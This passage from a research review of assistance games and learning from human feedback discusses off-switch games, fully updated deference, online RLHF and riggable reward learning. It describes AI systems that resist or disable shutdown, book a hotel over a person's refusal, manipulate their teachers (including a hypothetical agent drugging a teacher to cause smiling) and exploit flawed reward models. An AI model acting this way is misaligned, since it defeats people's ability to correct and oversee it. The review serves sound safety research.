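Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$. $C$ is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions depend closely on the action's value. The second term is the value that would be lost if the person overruled the robot at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain what to do, and the toddler's decisions have almost no relation to the value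 of the action, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't avoid this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less helpful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

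Overconfidence is the more worrying error. Neth considers a Rob that puts the hotel's value between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is then worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5. Rob does better to book without asking if Alice's answers misrepresent her wishes more than about 1.2% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the less confident Rob does better to ask unless more than about 31% of her answers are wrong.

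A system that is willing to listen may also be unwilling to obey. Suppose 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, and she says no. The confident Rob should now be 84% sure that she would dislike the hotel. But it expects any dislike to be mild and still sees a chance that she would love the place, so booking has the higher expected utility, by about 2.8. Rob would therefore listen to her answer and then book anyway. This is reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable, but Neth points out that the game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to get such details right. Neth also doubts that real systems would always value information, since an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally prefer not to learn.

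Even a perfectly rational person may not get the final say if the system knows something that the person doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has some code for deleting files. It can see whether the code is the old or the modern kind, but only the user knows which operating system the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely:

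| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Old operating system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New operating system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on the old system and approving on the new one, for an average of 1. The user on the old system then turns down old code that would have worked, because it might be modern. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. If the assistant could tell the user everything it saw, it could safely leave the decision to the user, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues also show that partial fixes can backfire, because giving the user more information sometimes makes the best assistant defer less.

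### When the system has learned enough

The gain from asking Alice fell from 8 to 0.5 as Rob became more confident, and it would be 0 if Rob were sure that she would like the hotel. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* bases an objection on this. A system that is unsure which of several utility functions is right may accept shutdown if it expects people to do better by the right one than it could by guessing. But it could also prevent the shutdown, learn everything it can from people, and then optimise. A capable system will often rate this above both shutting down and guessing. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

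In the first hotel example, if one in ten of Alice's answers is wrong, asking her is worth 15.4. If Rob could instead block her veto, work out her tastes reliably from her old hotel reviews, and then decide, that would be worth 18. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the off switch is the only source of information about what the person wants. They acknowledge in their original paper that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then choose.

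This matters little if Rob gets Alice's tastes right, since she ends up in better hotels, but it does matter if he gets them wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that is convinced people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask which colour they like, but once they answer, it has no reason to let anyone switch it off.

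Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about the objection. Russell replied that the paperclip AI could exist only if somebody gave it a prior that ruled out everything except paperclips. He argued that an AI with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. It would have to ask people even before continuing to observe, unless observing were certain to be harmless. He added that if the AI ended up with slightly wrong values that still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without it.

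Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people now know how to write to settle far from human values. Nobody would need to stop an AI with a perfect rule, but this doesn't help anyone whose rule has a mistake.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux of the dispute is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. That seems right to me, and it makes the objection mainly about misspecification.

 

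Misspecification is an error in the assumptions a system reasons with, and a broad prior protects against only some of these errors. If the system's model of human behavior is wrong, more evidence can make it more confident in the wrong values. For example, it might treat every cake a person takes on a day without apples as evidence that the person prefers cake. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that every rule anyone can state today would end in disaster, but the exchange contains no proof of this prediction.

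Arbital explains why we can't keep the system unsure by making it believe that watching people will teach it nothing more. The system defers to people because it thinks their behaviour reflects the right values, which would also make watching them informative.

### What people lose when an instruction becomes evidence

Carey shows that a small error can remove a robot's reason to obey. In one example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot reads the −50 as +54. The faulty robot then prefers the risky action whatever the person wants, so no order can change its choice. The person therefore has a 5% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than they can gain in all the other cases together.

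Adding a shutdown command makes no difference if the faulty robot treats it as evidence about the person's values, because the risky action still looks better to the robot. If the robot is built to always stop on command, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. This gives an average of 0.9.

A binding order to stop works even when the system is badly wrong about what people value. If the order counts only as evidence, the system interprets it using its prior and its model of humans, either of which may contain the mistake, so people lose this safeguard.

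A built-in stop command has weaknesses too. Carey's faulty robot will avoid receiving the command if it can. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes the sound robots shut down as well. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the command lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that overrides the rest of the system and that the system has no incentive to remove. Carey thinks this is feasible within assistance games but does not provide a design.

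People can lose control of a system even when its code has no bugs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. For the shape the person wants, the only good next move is to put a block at the side. For the other shape, the side and the top are equally good. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely if the person wants the first shape, so seeing one doubles the robot's estimate of the odds in favor of that shape. If the robot began more than two-thirds sure of the other shape, this isn't enough to change its mind. A block on top would only strengthen its mistaken belief, so the person has no move that stops it from building the wrong shape.

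Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves to inform it. Under that assumption, someone who wanted the other shape would have built on top, so a block at the side shows which shape the person wants. They prove that this works in a class of games where each goal can have a different move that identifies it. Some researchers worry that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to people's actions, which gives them more control over the outcome.

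### Helping people without inferring their rewards

Another approach is to give people more control over what happens, without working out what they want to do with it. Researchers call this control "empowerment". *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures it by how much a person's current action reveals about the future. Empowerment is zero if the same things will happen whatever the person does, and high if each action leads to a different future. The assistant learns to predict future situations with and without knowing the person's action, and earns reward for the difference between the two predictions.

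The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees people at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that people follow the Boltzmann rule, that their possible goals are spread evenly over every situation, and that they can eventually reach any situation. Real goals are much less evenly spread, so the theorem is better as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

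In one experiment, a simulated person had to reach a goal on a grid while the assistant moved obstacles. An older empowerment method did as well as the new one with two obstacles and learned faster. With more obstacles, the new method clearly did best, and the older one did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The researchers also used *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare dishes together, and trained the simulated cook to imitate recorded play. The table gives the average scores in three kitchens.

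| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring rewards | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Empowerment did best in every kitchen. However, the assistant that inferred rewards was a weak baseline, since it barely beat the random one in the first kitchen and did much worse in the third. The results show that an assistant can be useful without a reward model, but they give little evidence of how empowerment would compare with good inference. The researchers did not test the method with real people, and the assistant must be able to observe the person's actions.

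People also don't always want more control. A couple who have a child will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, and an assistant that maximised their options might try to talk them out of having one. The designer must also decide whose control to increase, since one person's may come at another's expense. It is also unclear whether such an assistant would accept being switched off. Ignoring the off switch would lower the person's empowerment by making their action less effective, but switching the assistant off could lower it too if they can do much more with the assistant running.

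## What does a system gain by getting feedback while it acts?

The most obvious gain is that the system can ask questions. The dinner assistant's receipts contain nothing about the Ethiopian restaurant that opened in March. Suppose a meal from there is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the household, and not ordering is worth 0. An assistant that has only the receipts gets 0 on average, whatever it decides. If it can first ask someone whose answer is always right, it orders only when the meal would be good, which is half the time. The interruption subtracts 1, so asking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 on average.

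If the answer is right only 80% of the time, a yes still leaves a 20% chance of a bad meal. Ordering after a yes is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and half of the answers are yes, so asking is worth 3 − 1 = 2. If fewer than 60% of the answers are right, the assistant does better not to interrupt anyone. (All of this assumes that the assistant wants to know the answer, and isn't just trying to get a yes.)

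Asking is worth less when the fixed data already help predict the answer. Suppose the household's old orders from a similar restaurant predict its reaction correctly 80% of the time. The assistant can then earn 3 on average without asking. A perfect answer would raise this by only 1, to 4, after subtracting 1 for the interruption. If the answer is also right only 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of those in the old orders, asking adds nothing and the assistant still loses 1 for the interruption. When the answer agrees with the old orders, the assistant does what it would have done anyway. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the assistant does no better by following the answer.

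### Correcting a system's own mistakes

A system can only request feedback on gaps that it detects. During training, it also gets into situations that the earlier data don't cover, often through its own mistakes. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a tray rarely tips it, so the demonstrations rarely show what to do when the tray tilts. A small mistake then puts the robot in an unfamiliar position, where it makes further mistakes.

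*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the form of RLHF that later work built on, includes an early test of feedback during training. The system normally requested comparisons between clips of its current behaviour throughout training, but one variant received all its comparisons at the start. A program that knew the true score stood in for people. On the video game *Pong*, the variant sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The agent's behaviour had changed since the early clips, and the reward model had captured only part of the goal.

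*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the gain can be for robots. The researchers started with partly trained policies for eight tasks. Each policy got either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs in which an operator watched the robot and took over when it was about to fail. They collected the corrected runs in four rounds of 25 and retrained the policy after each round. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot then completed the whole task by itself.

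| Task | Starting policy | With 100 more demonstrations | With 100 corrected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving strawberries (simulated) | 53% | 56% | 93% |
| Opening a fridge and picking up a radio (simulated) | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Boxing up books | 12% | 52% | 92% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 26% | 58% | 94% |

Each figure for a physical robot comes from only 25 attempts, but the averages are far apart. In the two simulated tasks, a person decided when to step in and a script made the corrective movements, which were probably more consistent than a person's would be.

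In the simulated tasks, most of the gain came from people responding to the robot's own mistakes, and much less came from updating the robot between rounds. In another condition, the researchers collected all 100 corrected runs while the robot ran its starting policy, without retraining in between. This single batch beat the extra demonstrations by 34 points on the strawberries and 50 on the fridge. Spreading the corrections over four rounds added another 4 and 10 points.

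The benefit of corrections also depends on which parts of the corrected runs the robot trains on. Ai and colleagues got the best final results by training on the original demonstrations and the moments when the operator was in control. When they trained on everything in the corrected runs, including what the robot did on its own, success on the strawberries fell to 11%, far below the starting policy's rate. The robot had probably learned to copy its own mistakes.

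### Fresh answers and fresh judgements

Online training has also done better in most recent comparisons with language models, but few of these involve people. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs of answers where one had scored higher than the other. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers before training, while in the online version, the current model wrote new ones at every step. An AI judge preferred the starting model's answers to a reference model's 27% of the time. Offline training raised this to 53%, and online training to 83%.

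The model that wrote the answers did not need constant updating. When the researchers refreshed it only every ten steps, the result was 82%. The differences were smaller in mathematics. On one test, accuracy rose from 47% to 54% with offline training and to 59% when the researchers refreshed the model every hundred steps.

In all of these runs, a fixed reward model or an automatic answer checker scored the answers. The answers were fresh, but any human judgements behind the scores were static. This is like the dinner assistant testing a new dish every evening on a program that predicts the household's reactions from past ones. The program might well predict that the household would find a curry bland, but it could not take into account that the daughter has since stopped eating meat. The experiment therefore supports using fresh answers but provides little evidence about fresh human input.

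Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, come closer to active feedback, because their system gets a new judgement on each new pair of answers. They compared four ways of training a model with nine billion parameters:

- The offline version collected all its comparisons on the starting model's answers.
- The periodic version trained a new model after every 25,600 comparisons and used it to write the next answers.
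- The online version adjusted both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons.
- The exploring version did the same, but also chose what to ask. It wrote sixteen answers to each prompt and asked about the two where a set of 100 reward estimates disagreed most about which was better.

The exploring version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to do as well as the offline version did with 200,000. Choosing what to compare helps because a preference between two answers that mean the same thing teaches the system almost nothing. For example, when asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the starting model produced pairs such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The method instead picked "positive" and "Neutral.", so a preference would favor one classification over another.

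Earlier online training methods also tended to get much worse after a while. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal. They expect a million comparisons with their method to match a billion offline, but they got this estimate by extending a curve well past the 200,000 comparisons they tested. A larger model trained on real human feedback simulated the people and also graded the results, so a policy that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would have received a higher grade.

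The advantage of online training can depend on the amount of feedback. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline training for protein structure prediction, using an automatic score instead of human feedback. In its results for a single protein, the two did about equally well with 100 scores. With 1,000, the online version reached an average of 0.71 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the offline version stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget.

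Fixed data sometimes work as well as feedback collected during training. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained two language models to give better answers in several languages and found that online training did not improve on offline training. But their fixed data were unusually well matched to the models, because each model had written 64 answers to every prompt shortly before training, and a reward model had scored them. When the answers came from a different model, the benefit shrank. Fixed data can therefore be close to what the system currently does, and that closeness may be most of what online training provides over a short run.

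Getting feedback on a system's new answers can even do harm if the labeller can't judge them well. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weaker AI model labelled the answers that a stronger one learned from. Offline training, which used a fixed set of answers, worked consistently better than training on the strong model's new answers. The paper's explanation is that the fixed answers resembled those the weak model had learned to judge, while the new ones did not. The labeller was a small AI model, so the result doesn't transfer directly to people, but people could have the same difficulty as systems produce work that is harder to judge.

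### Learning and acting in the same game

The methods so far learn a score and then pursue it, while an assistance game does both at once. Formally, it has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the assistant, and a set $\Theta$ of possible goals. The game begins by drawing a starting state and a goal $\theta$ from a known distribution. The human sees $\theta$ and the assistant does not. At each step $t$ both of them act, both receive the same reward $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$, and the state changes in a way that depends on both actions. A human policy $\pi_H$ and an assistant policy $\pi_R$ are good to the extent that they jointly achieve a high value of

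$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\big]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $J$ is the expected total over $T$ steps, with later rewards counting for less when $\gamma$ is below 1. The assistant's policy takes the whole history of states and actions as input because that history is its only evidence about $\theta$. The reward depends on the goal itself, and what the human says about the goal matters only as evidence.

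*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) shows that learning a reward function first and optimising it later amounts to an assistance game with two restrictions: the human can only communicate, and must finish doing so before the system acts. An assistant without these restrictions can make plans that depend on what it will learn later from the human. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy, without knowing which filling she wants. It makes the dough, which every pie needs, and waits to ask about the filling. A reward learner that can't ask again has to choose a filling based on what it already knows.

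An assistant can also wait to ask a question until the answer matters. In another example, the robot may find worms in an apple and have to choose between the bin and the compost. An assistant asks which one the person prefers only if it finds worms. A system that has to finish learning before it acts must ask about wormy apples in advance, along with everything else that might go wrong in a kitchen. An assistant can learn from the person's actions in the kitchen as well as from her answers.

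These are very small examples, and online RLHF can provide some of the same benefits by asking people for more feedback between rounds. For example, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proposes asking about the uncertain reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. But the usual form of RLHF scores one response at a time. According to *AssistanceZero*, this discourages a chat assistant from asking what the user meant, because the benefit of a clarifying question comes only later in the conversation.

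### Building houses with an assistant

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were very few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* used a building task in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible house plans and over 20,000 possible actions. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the person can see the plan. A block that brings the building closer to the plan earns a point, and one that takes it further away loses a point.

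A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed or broke were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, the paper's method, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A separate search procedure, adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to look ahead and decide what to do. With a simulated person, the trained assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179.

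The quality of the assistants depended heavily on the simulated person they trained with. Versions that pursued the plan almost optimally, as a simple human model would suggest, predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The better versions imitated recordings of five players, and the best of these also planned ahead.

In the human study, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked in random order alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that had only learned to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced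 blocks, it would remove the others too.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work on a much larger scale than before. It isn't yet evidence that they beat RLHF, because the researchers judged full RLHF too hard to apply to the building task and compared AssistanceZero only with simpler methods. The task also suited the approach. Training used a library of houses, so the researchers always knew the simulated person's goal and could score each block against it, and the human participants could see a transparent blueprint of the house they were supposed to build. For chat assistants, the researchers suggest writing a large collection of tasks and having one language model play the user while another judges whether the assistant completed the task, which would require the judge to be right about what counts as success.

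### What an assistant can guarantee

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies how well a person and an assistant can do when they play a simple game repeatedly and learn as they go. In each round, the person has a preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, then responds, and both see the reward. They have to develop something like a shared language, but the person can't use actions purely as signals because every action also affects the reward.

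With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ possible pairs of human and assistant policies, which makes it difficult to find a good one. The paper gives learning methods that avoid searching through them all. Over time, these methods guarantee an average reward of at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. Ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, the total shortfall from this level after $T$ rounds is at most about $T^{3/4}$. After 10,000 rounds, that is 0.1 per round, where the highest possible reward is 1. If the two players agree in advance on how to translate sequences of human actions into assistant policies, this limit falls to about $\sqrt{T}$, or 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds.

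The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more than 63% in every such game, unless two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same. This limit applies to worst-case guarantees, and a pair could do much better in a game with helpful structure, such as the structure of a house. The guarantee holds when preferences change from round to round, but only if their sequence is fixed before play begins. The paper shows that learning to help has fundamental limits if preferences can respond to what the assistant does.

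### When a mistake is permanent

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts from a case where a system can't learn safely by trial and error. The system has no information about two available actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. If it avoids both, it gives up the high rewards, but if it tries one, it can't undo the choice. Most theories of learning exclude such cases by assuming that a system can recover from any mistake and can therefore try everything.

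Plaut and colleagues let the system ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The system follows an ordinary learning method in familiar situations and asks for help when a situation is too different from those it has encountered. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about learning, the system's average performance approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. This holds even if there are infinitely many possible situations.

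The proof assumes that the system can reliably measure how similar two situations are and can apply what it learned in one to others like it. These assumptions are hard to meet when a dangerous situation looks just like a safe one. The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If one number describes a situation, the bound on the average shortfall falls tenfold when the number of steps grows 10,000-fold. If describing it takes ten numbers, the same reduction requires about $10^{22}$ times as many steps. The system also learns what the mentor would do without learning what the mentor values, so it can copy the mentor's mistakes, including ones that can't be undone.

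### Time, delay and hard questions

Active feedback takes up people's time. In *Robots that Collaborate* (2026), people actively corrected the robots for 8–13% of each correction run, or between 6 and 14 seconds. Ai and colleagues found that the time operators spent in control fell by 72% from the first round to the fourth. But they did not measure the time someone had to spend watching the robot to know when to step in. That time may not fall as the robot fails less often.

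Getting feedback while the system acts also slows down development. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) says online RLHF requires frequent human feedback, real-time updates to a large model, and continuous deployment to produce new answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) compromises by working in batches, so that nobody has to judge answers while training is running. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that this compromise needn't lose much, at least if the batches are small.

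Another way to save time is to use a small set of stored human judgements to train a model that can score the remaining data. Written criticism gives a system more information than a bare preference, but it is expensive to collect. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had written human criticism for only some of their data. They trained a second model to predict how well an AI judge's criticism would match a person's, and used it on the rest. They kept updating this model because the judge changed during training. The results were comparable to having human criticism for all the data. The updates keep the second model current with the judge, but not with changes in what people think.

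Some questions are easier for people to answer than others. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had people rate one piece of robot behaviour at a time on a scale such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", instead of comparing pieces. Participants reported little mental effort. The method can also divide bad behaviour into finer categories early in training, when it is common, and merge them later.

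A better scale won't help people who can't tell whether the work is good. Asghari and colleagues expect comparing answers to become too hard for people as AI systems improve. They suggest that an AI could help by framing the comparison, for instance by giving a reason why one answer is better, which a person then checks. The person's judgement would then depend partly on which reason the AI gave.

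## Why would a system that learns while acting try to steer its teacher?

An AI that chooses which reason to show a person has some control over what that person concludes. Whether it gains from using that control depends on how it is rewarded. A system that maximises a reward function while still learning it from people can gain by steering the learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when this happens.

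### A rule that turns histories into goals

In this model, the system's experience is a history $h = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_n o_n$ of alternating actions and observations. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every complete history. A learning process $\rho$ is a rule that takes a complete history and returns a probability for each reward function, $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. For instance, a dinner assistant's rule might assign probability 1 to the reward function for vegetarian meals if anybody mentions being vegetarian.

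The system can't be sure how its surroundings will respond to its actions, so it also has a prior $\xi$, which gives a probability to each possible environment. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

For each history that the policy might produce, the formula weights the score under each reward function by the probability that the learning process ends with that function. The history therefore affects both the score under each reward function, $R(h)$, and the weight that score receives, $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. A system with a fixed reward function can raise its score only by improving the outcome, but this one can also raise it by influencing which reward function it learns.

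The definition of a learning process is broad enough to include things that hardly seem like learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, gives the example of a coin lying on a rock. Someone must predict which side will be up in two hours and can visit the coin once before then. They start by giving heads a 50% chance, and after a visit they predict the side they last saw. The visitor is free to turn the coin over, and the rule works just as well if they do, even though it looks like ordinary learning.

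### The child who asks a parent

In the paper's running example, a child is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child can ask one parent, and adopts whichever career that parent names. A banker's goals are easier to achieve, so the child earns 10 under the banker's reward function, $R_B$, and 1 under the doctor's, $R_D$. The learning rule stays the same throughout, but whether the child can exploit it depends on the child's prior about what the parents would say.

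| The child's prior | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say either | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

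In the last row, the child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father to a reward of 1, so a child who maximises reward asks the mother and learns nothing new from her answer.

To define riggable learning exactly, let $e(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$ be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history $h$. A process is unriggable if, from every point $h_m$ that the system might reach, the expected average

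$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable. An unriggable learner may find out more or less depending on what it does, but its choice of actions can't push the expected conclusion in any direction. Checking a weather forecast is like this. It may make someone more or less confident of rain, but they can't expect the act of checking to move them towards rain. With either of the first two priors, the child's expected average is $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ whichever parent the child asks. With the last prior, it is $R_B$ for the mother and $R_D$ for the father.

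Uninfluenceable learning is learning about a fact that the learner's actions cannot change. Formally, there must be some assignment $\eta$ of reward functions to environments $\mu$ such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The history then counts only as evidence about which environment the system is in. If the parents agree, the child is either in an environment where the answer is "banker" or in one where it is "doctor", and asking either parent reveals which.

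If the parents answer independently, no such assignment exists. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of $R_B$ and a child who asks the father becomes certain of $R_D$, so both would have to be the right function in that world.

Ryan Carey, commenting on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), tentatively compared the two conditions to the effects of a treatment. Uninfluenceable learning is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient, while unriggable learning is like one with an average effect of zero, which might still help half the patients and harm the rest.

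That balance is easily upset. Suppose the parents answer independently, and the child overhears the father praising the local hospital. The chance that he would say "banker" falls to 20%, while the mother's stays at 50%. Asking her is now worth 5.5 on average and asking him 2.8, so the process is now riggable. If the child had known that the parents agreed, the same remark would have lowered both chances equally, and the child would still have no reason to prefer asking one parent over the other.

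It can also be hard to guess which rules are riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses the puzzle of two guards, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. An AI must find out from them whether people prefer cake or death. Under a hasty rule, the AI immediately asks a guard at random and treats the answer as true. Under a more careful rule, it works out which guard is truthful and adopts that guard's answer once it is certain. Only the careful rule is riggable. If death is easier to bring about and the truthful guard will probably say "cake", the AI can avoid ever becoming certain, or use the delay to force the guard to say "death". The hasty rule often produces the wrong goal, but the AI cannot choose which goal it produces.

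### Steering without shifting the average

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. On heads, it plays white and earns 1 if white wins; on tails, it plays black and earns 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions while leaving the sides as they are. Each reward function has a 50% chance whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent earns its reward by losing. Losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent makes the swap.

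A dinner assistant could similarly steer a household that wants pizza and curry equally often. It could get them to ask for pizza when the pizzeria is quick and curry when the curry house is. They would still ask for each equally often, but no longer on the evenings they would have chosen themselves.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no policy can change the facts that determine the goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the converse nearly holds. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a different set of possible environments, that gives the system the same chance of each observation and the same average reward function after every history. A policy's value depends only on those two things, so the best policy is the same for both processes.

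This is less reassuring than it may sound, because it means that even the chess agent's behaviour is the best policy for some uninfluenceable process. Imagine a world in which a hidden fact determines whether white ought to win, and suppose white ought to. If the agent leaves the reward functions alone, the coin lands heads, and the agent plays white and tries to win. If it swaps them, the coin lands tails, and the agent plays black and tries to lose. (If white ought not to win, the coin lands the other way in each case.) The goal is now a fact that the agent can't change, and swapping affects only which side it plays. A real coin doesn't respond to swaps this way, but the agent can't tell the imagined world from the real one. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the equivalence may need "impossible" environments like this one. A designer who has shown that a process is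 unriggable therefore still has to check that the fact the process is supposed to learn about exists.

A learning process can give a system an incentive to influence its teacher even if it learns about a real fact or never changes its conclusion. In a comment on the same post, Koen Holtman imagines a reward function that measures how much the teacher smiles, and a learning process that gives this function a probability of 1 whatever happens. The agent can't change what it learns, but it can score higher by giving the teacher drugs that cause smiling. Holtman thinks this mathematical approach is probably a dead end unless researchers add conditions that treat the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment. His example shows that the definitions aren't a complete test of safety, because they cover only the incentive to steer people in order to change the system's own goal, and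 this agent steers the teacher to score higher on a goal that stays fixed.

### Paying for an easier goal

Steering the learning process can reduce a system's reward, and the system may accept that loss even when no goal justifies it. Suppose the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

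| | Reward under $R_B$ | Reward under $R_D$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask the mother** | 9 | 0 |
| **Ask the father** | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both the banker's function and the doctor's. But the child applies $R_B$ after asking the mother and $R_D$ after asking the father, so the child compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a system sacrifices reward with certainty when it chooses a policy whose every possible result is worse than every result of some other policy, under every reward function the system might adopt. They prove that the best policy never does this if the learning process is unriggable, meaning that the system's actions can't shift the average reward function. In that case, a policy that is worse under all the functions is also worse under their average.

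They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling changes what each reward function rewards but keeps the learning rule and preserves averages between functions. The proof shows how to build such a relabelling for any riggable process. In the child's case, the new banker function could give 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, while the new doctor function gives −1 and 0. The child would ask the mother and get a reward of 1, because asking the father would lead to the doctor function and a reward of 0.

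A riggable system doesn't always give up reward. In the original example, the child lost nothing by asking the mother. The theorem shows that the learning rule alone doesn't prevent such losses, and whether they happen depends on the reward functions.

### What simple learners do

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts one square south of some money and one square north of a stethoscope, with the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every step. The first parent the agent reaches determines which function applies. If it reaches neither, each function counts for half.

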